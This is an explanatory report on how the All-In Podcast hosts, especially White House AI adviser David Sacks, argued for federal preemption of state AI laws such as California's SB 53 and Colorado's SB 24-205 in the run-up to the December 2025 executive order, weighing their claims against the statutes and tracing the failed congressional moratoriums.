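# The All-In Podcast and the December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

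## What is the All-In Podcast, and why were state AI laws in dispute in 2025?

The All-In Podcast is an American talk show on business, technology and politics. Its hosts are the technology investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. From January 2025 Sacks also advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence, and he helped shape the executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Earlier that year, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed to block state AI laws through legislation. All-In argued for the same policy in the months before the order. For much of 2025, Sacks discussed the policy on the show with his co-hosts, who are also his friends, while working on it at the White House.

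### The show and its hosts

The All-In Podcast's website advertises "insider takes on business, technology, and society", and the hosts call themselves the "besties". Palihapitiya founded and runs the investment firm Social Capital. Friedberg is a venture capitalist and the chief executive of Ohalo Genetics, a plant-breeding company. *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (Office of the Federal Register, 2025) describes Calacanis as a "podcaster, author, and entrepreneur". He also invests in startups. Sacks was an early chief operating officer of PayPal and later became a venture investor, mainly through his firm Craft Ventures. He won a national following through the podcast, according to Fortune (2025).

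The size of the show's audience is unclear. In a summer 2025 episode, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Calacanis boasted that the head of the chip company Nvidia had confirmed All-In as the number one podcast in the world, but he was not citing a measurement. The guests are better evidence of the show's standing. Trump came on during the 2024 campaign, and Sacks has said he never expected to go into government before that. Sacks also held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. Two of his co-hosts were somewhat less enthusiastic about Trump. Calacanis said in the summer 2025 episode that he was "in like" with Trump, not in love, and Friedberg held back a full endorsement because of federal spending.

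### Sacks's White House post

Trump announced David Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024. His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, though most people called him the "AI czar". He held the post until March 2026 as a special government employee, a category for outsiders who work temporarily for the federal government. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that he would not have to sell his assets but would have to stay out of matters that could affect them.

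The White House loosened that second condition in March 2025, when its counsel waived Sacks's conflicts of interest on general questions about the digital asset industry, as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* reported. The New York Times later counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast*.

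A special government employee may legally serve at most 130 days in any period of 365 consecutive days. A day counts if the government pays for it or if the employee does more than trivial work on it. The lighter ethics rules for these employees depend on this limit, so Sacks could remain a partner at Craft Ventures, and draw pay there, only as long as his government work was temporary. In September 2025, eight lawmakers who opposed the administration asked him for a list of the days he had worked. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) gave 25 July as the 130th business day of Trump's term.

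That arithmetic shows only that Sacks would have exceeded the limit if he had worked full-time. The White House said that he counted only the days on which he did the job, and *David Sacks' rules for success in Trump's Washington* (Smith, 2025) described him as tracking those days carefully and having some to spare. There was no public count, so outsiders could not check whether he had stayed within the limit. Counting was difficult because he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley, and a few serious phone calls from California could count as a day of work. He also remained a host of the podcast.

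### Two state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, but states were passing their own. Legislators in 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws in 2025, according to a Transparency Coalition count cited in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California passed the most, followed by Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas, so Republican states were passing AI laws too. The All-In hosts and the leaked draft of Trump's order both singled out two laws that have little in common, one from California and one from Colorado.

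Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, on 29 September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not punish staff who warn of serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law does not require official approval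 before a model is released. It also overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject, which helps avoid a patchwork within California.

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in May 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems that help make consequential decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both developers of these systems and businesses that use them must take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A business that uses such a system can show reasonable care by running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and reviewing the system every year. It must also tell people when the system plays a substantial part in a decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically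 feasible. These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed them in August 2025.

SB 53 therefore applies to a few very large companies, while the Colorado law applies to many ordinary businesses, including ones that have never trained a model.

### What preemption means

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains that courts look above all at what Congress intended when deciding whether a federal statute displaces a state one. Sometimes Congress states its intention explicitly. In other cases, courts infer it because federal rules already cover the whole subject or because the state's rule interferes with them.

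Congress could preempt some state AI laws by legislation, but the president generally cannot do so alone, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025). The same is true in shipping. Suppose a state requires every oil tanker in its ports to carry extra navigation equipment. Congress can end that requirement by passing a statute, and the Supreme Court has held that a federal law on port safety displaced state rules for shipping. But if Congress does nothing and the president signs an order declaring that tankers need no such equipment, the shipowner still has to obey the state, because an executive order is an instruction to federal officials.

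An executive order alone cannot displace state law, but the president could tell an agency to write a regulation on tanker equipment, and a valid federal regulation can displace state law. The agency needs power from Congress to write it, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains, and an executive order likewise must rest on a statute or one of the president's own constitutional powers. In 2025, very little federal law provided such power over AI.

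People have argued over preemption along similar lines in many other industries. Supporters want uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents want states to be free to experiment and citizens to hold a government closer to them accountable. In AI, supporters made the "patchwork" argument that differing rules in 50 states burden AI companies, especially start-ups. They added that this burden would help China catch up.

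### The moratorium

At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". On 22 May the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The bill set no federal AI standard to replace the rules it would have suspended.

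The ban was part of a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget out of such bills, and a plain ban on state laws looked like one. So in early June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a funding condition, requiring states to pause their AI rules if they wanted additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, Congress's $42.45 billion fund for internet access. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

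The amount of money a state would have risked by regulating AI was also disputed. The text offered $500 million in new funds, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would have lost access only to those. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the federal government could withdraw all of the $42.45 billion already promised and attach the new condition when it paid the money out again. Cruz rejected that reading. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, found that a later revision resolved nearly all of its concerns about existing money, though some wording remained ambiguous. The view that only new funds were at risk therefore looks closer to the final text, but a governor with broadband contracts to honour still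 had reason to worry.

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors. The governors were led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been a press secretary to Trump in his first term. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let AI companies sell dangerous products with no accountability.

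Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican in the dispute. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Critics cited in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) said that, even with the exemptions, states would have been unable to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

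Republican opponents gave several reasons. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted, and she warned in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Sanders defended the right of states to make their own rules. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that other senators thought their states already had good AI laws or worried about popular internet grants. The conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, made a more tactical argument that California and New York could afford to refuse the broadband money and keep their laws, while small conservative states with many rural residents could not. The condition would therefore have restricted the states that worried Republicans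 least.

The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to strike the provision after his deal collapsed, but he maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, who had fought the moratorium, also said that it had seemed likely to survive just hours before the vote. Blackburn did not reject preemption itself. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she asked Congress to pass federal protections for children and privacy first. The vote was a clear refusal to suspend state laws with nothing in their place, but it is much weaker evidence of how senators would treat a federal law that set its own rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for the subject,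 promised to keep working for preemption.

### All-In goes to Washington

Three weeks after the vote, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a 28-page document that Sacks had helped produce. All-In hosted the launch as a live podcast in a Washington auditorium, together with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks sat on stage with his co-hosts as they interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, called the event a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy".

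In his speech, Trump returned to the idea that the Senate had just rejected. "We need one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states," he said, as reported in Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Only Congress could readily create such a standard. But the Action Plan also raised the possibility of limiting some federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI laws. This was similar to the broadband condition, except that federal agencies would now apply it.

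The hosts discussed the event in their next episode. Friedberg, who had organised it in ten days, said it was meant to counter the belief that AI merely destroys jobs. He congratulated Sacks on the plan and on the executive orders that Trump had signed that day. Sacks compared Trump's speech to John F. Kennedy's call for a space race, and expected the idea of an AI race to be "the dominant frame on AI policy for years to come".

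## What did the All-In hosts argue, and how well do their arguments hold?

The hosts spent the last 23 minutes of the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models, State AI Regulation* discussing state AI laws on 3 October 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53. All four disliked what California and Colorado had done, but they disagreed about what should replace it, and Calacanis was not sure that Washington should decide at all.

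### The bill count and the start-ups

Sacks described a "regulatory frenzy", saying that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than 1,000 in total, and that 118 had already become law. He gave no source. By his figures, almost nine in ten of the bills had not passed. The Transparency Coalition counted closer to 70 laws, probably because it defined an AI law differently. Either total is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, because a law that binds model developers counts the same as a law about a state agency's own software.

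He was fairly mild about SB 53 itself. He said that if states only wanted reports on safety risks, it would be red tape but "wouldn't be so bad". He objected that 50 states would each want different reports, on different deadlines, sent to different agencies, which would be "a trap for startups".

SB 53 is a bad example of such a trap. About four minutes earlier, Calacanis had mentioned its revenue threshold of half a billion dollars, but nobody connected the two points. A company below that threshold has duties only if it has trained a model large enough for the law to cover, and training one costs at least tens of millions of dollars. If all fifty states copied SB 53, the laws would be a nuisance for OpenAI and Google, but most start-ups would never have to file a report.

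Sacks also made a prediction that is harder to dismiss. He called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent" and said that its sponsor, the California state senator Scott Wiener, and his allies had 17 more AI bills waiting. Later laws might well reach smaller companies. Colorado's already did, and Sacks would have had a better case about start-ups if he had based it on that law. It excused some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its paperwork if they only used an AI system and did not train it on their own data, but it had no such exemption for small developers. A five-person company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to document its testing, publish a statement about its systems and tell the attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering a problem. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents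 more than 300 companies, complained that the law's definition of AI could describe all software.

### The mortgage example

Sacks also argued that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" would bring back "woke AI", by which he meant models that developers have adjusted to fit progressive ideas about race and sex. He gave the example of a mortgage loan officer who reviews applications with a model's help. The form doesn't include race, and the officer uses neutral criteria such as credit ratings and financial holdings. If a protected group still fared worse, Sacks said, Colorado could find the decisions discriminatory and hold the model's developer liable too, even though the model gave a truthful answer. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quoted him as concluding that developers could comply only by building "a new DEI layer into the models", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion.

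Sacks was right that the law covers lending and can reach a company that never meant to discriminate. Governor Jared Polis also disliked that it covered unintentional discrimination. In his signing letter, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reconsider before the law took effect.

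But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Sacks included "unlawful" when he described the definition but left it out when he applied it to his example. On the natural reading, unequal approval rates do not break the law unless some other rule makes the inequality unlawful. Fair-lending law has traditionally let a lender defend a neutral criterion that serves a real business need, provided no less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. A lender whose credit ratings predict repayment would therefore have a reasonable defence.

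Even if the disparity were unlawful, the developer would not be automatically liable. It must take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, but only those that arise from uses it intended or agreed to by contract. If it has met the law's documentation and disclosure requirements, the court presumes that it took reasonable care, and the attorney general has to show otherwise. Only the attorney general can sue under the law. A company that finds and fixes a violation through its own testing also has a defence if it follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

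Many mortgage lenders might have avoided these duties. A bank or credit union complies automatically if its regulators already examine its use of AI under rules at least as strict as the law's. The law also exempts systems developed or approved by institutions that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An independent mortgage company with its own scoring software probably could not rely on either exemption, so it best fits Sacks's example.

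The statute does not require anyone to add a "DEI layer" or otherwise change a model's answers. The most plausible version of Sacks's worry is that a nervous developer might still do so, because smaller gaps between groups would attract fewer investigations. The statute also excludes AI used solely to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination from its definition of algorithmic discrimination, but it does not require such uses. The law covers systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a home, and National Law Review noted that most current uses of generative AI fall outside it.

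Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May 2026 with a version that left out the bias audits and a DEI provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

### One national rule

Palihapitiya called the state laws "really, really dumb" and wanted "a complete moratorium" while the federal government worked out a single set of rules. Friedberg also wanted preemption, but he described a law in which Congress would set standards for AI and spell out what states can and cannot do. The difference matters because in July the Senate had rejected much the same moratorium that Palihapitiya wanted, while Friedberg's version at least resembled what Blackburn had said she might accept.

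Palihapitiya's main evidence came from the car industry. California has its own emissions standards, and he said that two sets of rules had driven most carmakers to the edge of profitability or into heavy losses. With 50 sets, he argued, AI would be unable to produce "any positive economic output". He offered no figures, and carmakers' profits depend on many things besides California's standards.

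The history of car emissions rules also gives Sacks less support than it seems to. Since 1967 Congress has barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, with an exception for California, and it later let other states copy California's rules. Carmakers have therefore faced at most two standards, and Sacks was wrong to say there had been no federal one. This is a working example of a compromise that none of the hosts proposed, in which Congress limits the number of standards but lets one state set stricter ones.

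Calacanis thought California's rules had been worth the money. He said, without giving a source, that they had removed 70% of the state's pollution, and he recalled smog in Los Angeles that took years off people's lives. Sacks replied that California's market is so big that its standards end up applying everywhere. He said carmakers cannot build different models for different states, but Calacanis pointed out that they had done so.

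Sacks's two complaints in this exchange are in tension as arguments for preemption. If companies must satisfy 50 different rulebooks, the problem is cost and confusion, but if they all build to California's standard, there is in practice one rulebook, which Californians wrote for everybody else. Both problems can occur at once, since a company might sell the same model everywhere and still have to send incident reports to 50 agencies. But they call for different remedies. A common reporting form would deal with much of the paperwork without stopping any state from regulating. Congress could stop California from setting the national standard only by taking away some of the state's power to legislate.

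Sacks also argued more generally that an American start-up that wins at home has won the largest market in the world, whereas a British or Dutch one must then work through the rules of some 30 other countries. He linked this to the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. His economic argument is sensible, but it supports uniform rules without showing that they should be light. The European Union dealt with its own patchwork of rules by passing a single AI Act, which the Trump administration regards as a burden on innovation.

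Calacanis remained "torn". He had moved to Texas for freedoms he could not find elsewhere, and he liked that Americans can choose a state with the taxes, gun laws or abortion laws they prefer. He disliked Colorado's law, but he also worried about federal overreach and said that presidents from Obama to Trump had used too much executive power. He then told Sacks that he trusted him to "come up with something good", ten weeks before Trump signed the executive order.

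### Punishing harm

Friedberg's deeper objection was that most of the state laws let officials inspect and approve private companies' tools instead of punishing anyone for causing harm. He compared this to making every factory report on its risk of a nuclear explosion, whether or not it handles nuclear material. He said a proper law would provide that "if your AI kills someone, you are going to jail", and he thought existing statutes already covered much of this. He added that nobody had responded to misuse of the internet by demanding government approval for everything on it.

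Neither SB 53 nor the Colorado law requires approval before a company releases a model, so Friedberg's description fits them badly. His principle of punishing harm after it occurs still deserves to be taken seriously, because legislators don't have to predict how a technology will go wrong and careful companies can get on with their work. It works best when somebody can trace the harm and whoever caused it can pay for the damage. It works much less well for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, because a prison sentence would do little for the victims and few companies could compensate them all.

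The principle is also no reason to favour Congress over the states, because a state can write a law that punishes harm and a federal agency can demand paperwork. The moratorium the House passed in May 2025 exempted state laws with criminal penalties, so states could still have passed the kind of law Friedberg wanted.

Calacanis could not name anything bad that AI does in the world "that isn't covered by existing laws," and he ended the episode by asking listeners to email him if they could.

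Sexual deepfakes are one answer. Many state laws on intimate images dealt with real photographs and did not clearly cover software-generated ones. States amended their laws, and in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. By October, existing law did cover much of this harm, but only because legislators had recently filled the gap. State AI laws are part of existing law, so it makes little sense to cite them as proof that states have nothing left to do.

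Secrecy is another answer, though it is more a danger than a completed harm. Before SB 53, a developer that discovered that its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no general duty under American law to tell the authorities. Criminal law would apply to whoever used the weapon.

The hosts' argument about discrimination holds up better. Sacks said that discrimination was already illegal, and he was largely right, since Colorado's definition covers only "unlawful" treatment or impact. But this weakens his mortgage example, because a law that merely repeats an existing ban can hardly also outlaw honest lending. Colorado mainly added duties to take care, warn people and hear appeals, which might help a rejected job applicant who would otherwise never learn that software had marked her down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which wanted Polis to veto the bill, complained that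 legislators had introduced it before anyone comprehensively studied the gaps in existing law. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the four hosts, who took their failure to think of a gap as evidence that there were none.

### China, blue states and "doomers"

By 7 November, twelve days before the draft order leaked, the hosts had moved on to China and party politics. The investor Brad Gerstner joined them for the episode (transcribed by Cockatoo). Calacanis introduced the subject by quoting Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." Huang had blamed power shortages and state-by-state regulation, but soon softened his claim, saying in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind".

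Palihapitiya agreed with the original remark. He said America was running "with one hand tied behind our back" and gave the example of Cursor, an American coding tool that had replaced Anthropic's model with a Chinese one. State law seems to have had little to do with that switch, since SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026 and Colorado had postponed its law. In October, Palihapitiya had given a simpler explanation for a similar switch at his own software company, 8090, saying the open-source model was "materially cheaper".

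Addressing Republicans who defended states' rights, Sacks said that a quarter of all state AI bills were in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and that AI companies would design their models to suit those states, whatever Texas or Florida wanted. The figure is less striking than he made it sound, because about 23% of Americans live in those four states. His point about market power is stronger, because a company may well find it cheaper to build one model that satisfies California than to maintain two.

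His account of Colorado's law had become less precise. He now said algorithmic discrimination meant that "the model says something bad about a protected group", which would make the law a speech code. The statute covers decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, not offensive remarks by a chatbot.

Sacks made an openly political argument. He said Republicans had learned to rely on the states under Biden, when conservatives accused the government of pressing technology companies to censor them. Now that Republicans held Washington, he said, the situation was "completely reversed", and they should let Trump rather than Democratic governors write the rules. He conceded that one could argue the constitutional question either way, and that Congress should leave some areas to the states. His political argument is a weak reason for permanent preemption because Republicans will not always hold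 Washington. A future Democratic president and Congress could use the same federal power to write the rules Sacks feared, and Texas would then have much less room to object.

Gerstner was worried about public opinion. He said Americans blamed AI for job losses and higher electricity bills, and Republican members of Congress had told him they were afraid to mention it. Sacks blamed the negative opinion on donations from three technology billionaires. He said Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin had given more than $1 billion to "doomer" groups, which had created hundreds of organisations to spread fear of AI. His source was an article by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, which is linked in the episode's notes (All-In, 2025).

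The funding explains little of the opposition to preemption, though it is worth knowing about. Sanders and the other Republican governors objected that states should make their own rules, and Blackburn raised concerns about children and musicians. People can also object to higher electricity bills without a think tank persuading them to.

The show gave the order itself less attention than it had given the arguments for it. All-In's segment lists for 13 December, two days after the signing, and 19 December do not mention the order, though the hosts may have discussed it in passing. All-In returned to the subject in a Davos interview released on 23 January 2026, in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented a national framework as the solution to a patchwork of 50 state regimes, much as Sacks had done in October.

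### Sacks's investments and the show's defence of him

On 30 November 2025, between the leak of the draft order and the signing, five New York Times reporters published *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). They counted Sacks's investments and reported that he had given friends in the industry remarkable access to the White House and had sometimes recommended policies that went against national security advice. They concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally.

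In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that Sacks leave his post. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that his permissions to work on matters touching his own investments were "sham ethics waivers" and resembled "a presidential pardon in advance". In her view, they lacked the objective analysis a proper waiver needs.

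Dozens of technology executives and investors defended Sacks on X, as did his co-hosts. According to Gizmodo, Calacanis wondered aloud about buying up New York Times shares and joining the board. In All-In's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025), released on 6 December, Sacks denied the allegations. He said that government service had cost him money and that the article was meant to scare experienced people away from it. The other hosts also warned that such coverage would discourage people from serving.

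Outside the show, the technology newsletter Stratechery said the article "failed on its own terms" and missed better questions about why the government relied on someone like Sacks. The count of 449 companies "with ties to" AI is also a loose measure, because most software companies now have some connection to AI.

The defence did not settle the matter, because Sacks could have lost money by selling some assets and still stand to gain from those he kept. His public filings do not fully show what he sold, as SFGate's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger* also noted, so outsiders cannot work out whether he gained or lost overall. An adviser can also have a conflict of interest without making a profit. In the October episode, for example, Sacks argued that state laws would trap start-ups, and he has spent much of his career investing in start-ups.

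Sacks's co-hosts were poorly placed to press him on this. Calacanis and Palihapitiya also invest in technology companies, and Gerstner told listeners in November that he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These investments don't make their arguments wrong, but they help explain why Calacanis had to make the case for state regulation himself, as an exercise, with nobody present who believed in it. The episodes are good evidence of the reasons Sacks was willing to give in public while he worked on the policy, including a few that an official statement would probably have left out. They are much weaker evidence of what the state laws required, since none of the others noticed when Sacks left the word "unlawful" out of Colorado's definition.

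## How did a leaked draft become a signed order, and what was Sacks's part?

Trump signed the order 22 days after a draft of it leaked. The draft was on hold for about half of that time while Republicans tried to get a similar result through the annual defence bill. Sacks was active in both efforts.

### The leak

On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were circulating a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to StateScoop, they wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump backed the idea the next day on Truth Social. He wrote that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", meaning investment in AI, and called for one federal standard, either in the NDAA or in a separate bill.

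The six-page draft order, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked on Wednesday 19 November. FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption* described a copy labelled "deliberative" and "predecisional". The draft would have told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The Commerce Department would have listed state laws that conflicted with federal policy and denied some broadband money to the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have looked for ways to override state rules, and White House staff would have written a preemption bill for Congress.

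Trump was due to sign the draft on Friday, 21 November. Instead, two sources said that day that the White House had put it on hold, according to Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025). The White House gave no reason. By then, Democrats, consumer groups and some of Trump's supporters had attacked the draft. One of those supporters, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that "Federalism must be preserved."

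### Sacks and the draft

Much of the early coverage was about how much power the draft gave Sacks. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* described a summary of the draft in which he was involved in most of the work assigned to agencies. Nguyen's *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* went further and reported that every official carrying out the order would have had to consult him.

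That is a slight exaggeration. The chairmen of the FCC and the FTC would have had to consult only Sacks. The attorney general and the commerce secretary would have had to consult him and three other senior White House officials, and the section on broadband money and other grants did not mention him. He and the White House's director of legislative affairs would also have written the preemption bill together. Nguyen noted that the draft left out the White House science office, but its director, Michael Kratsios, was one of the three other officials. Sacks would still have had remarkable influence for a part-time adviser. A technology policy adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong, but that the draft was "definitely a consolidation" of Sacks's power.

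It is less clear who wrote the order. Michigan Public carried an NPR report that Sacks "helped shape" it, and that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he argued for it. Bloomberg reported that he had "championed" it. GMT8 Press' *The Trump administration vigorously promotes executive orders to prevent states from regulating* (2025) stated that he led the drafting, but this short, apparently machine-translated news item is too weak to settle the question alone.

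The draft's wording is another clue to Sacks's involvement. On 14 October he had posted on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted him as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Five weeks later, the draft, without naming Anthropic, blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", who were "responsible for inciting these laws".

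The two passages make the same accusation in nearly the same words, so Sacks probably influenced the draft. He may not have written it, because his post was public and anyone in the White House could have borrowed from it. Other parts of the draft may have come from elsewhere. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim saw a resemblance between the litigation task force and an idea in a recent paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

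The accusation fits California's SB 53 badly, because Anthropic had endorsed a law that weighs most on companies of its own size.

### The defence bill

With the order on hold, supporters of preemption focused on Congress. Scalise and Ted Cruz circulated proposed language on Capitol Hill, and Sacks led the final push to get it into the NDAA, according to Insurance Journal. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, wrote on X, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025).

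Nobody published the text, and there may never have been a single version. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) described several proposals in circulation on 20 November, ranging from limited preemption to language that mirrored California's new law, even though the leaked draft had attacked that law as "complex and burdensome". A source told TechCrunch, in a report reposted as BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, that negotiators were trying to narrow the measure so that states might keep their authority over areas such as children's safety and transparency. Opponents were therefore fighting a "moratorium" without having seen its terms, which may have become milder during the talks.

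The proposal arrived late, and MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in its own version of the NDAA. The leaders of the armed services committees, who were negotiating the final text, did not want a dispute over AI in a bill they had to pass. The NDAA also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, unlike the budget bill that had carried the first moratorium. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats from Massachusetts, urged their colleagues to oppose the whole defence bill if it included a moratorium. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language.

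Republicans were divided too. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against preemption, as did Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist. Axios summarised their complaint as a "Big Tech bailout". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said on 2 December that the White House was looking for something that worked "but preserves states' rights", and that both sides were "kind of dug in".

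Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the NDAA the same day. He told reporters that the NDAA needed "a separate coalition" and "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but that Republicans were looking for other places to put the measure, according to PYMNTS. The final text congressional leaders released on 7 December did not include AI preemption. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican and frequent critic of large technology companies, wrote on X: "This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT."

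Scalise's procedural explanation is true but incomplete. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* gave a more political one, that supporters had twice opened by proposing to preempt state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. That had united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon against them, though they otherwise agree on little. The article is persuasive about the opening offer, but the reports of narrower drafts suggest that some negotiators had understood the problem and ran out of time or trust.

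### "One Rulebook"

By Wednesday 3 December, people in Washington had heard that the executive order had been revived. That night, Bannon devoted a long segment of his podcast, *War Room*, to stopping it. Nguyen reported in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that policy experts and political operatives, including some who favoured preemption, were asking their White House contacts to persuade Trump that such an aggressive order would be political suicide. Several of them put their hopes in Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Polls showed that most Americans in both parties opposed a moratorium, and Republicans faced congressional elections in 2026.

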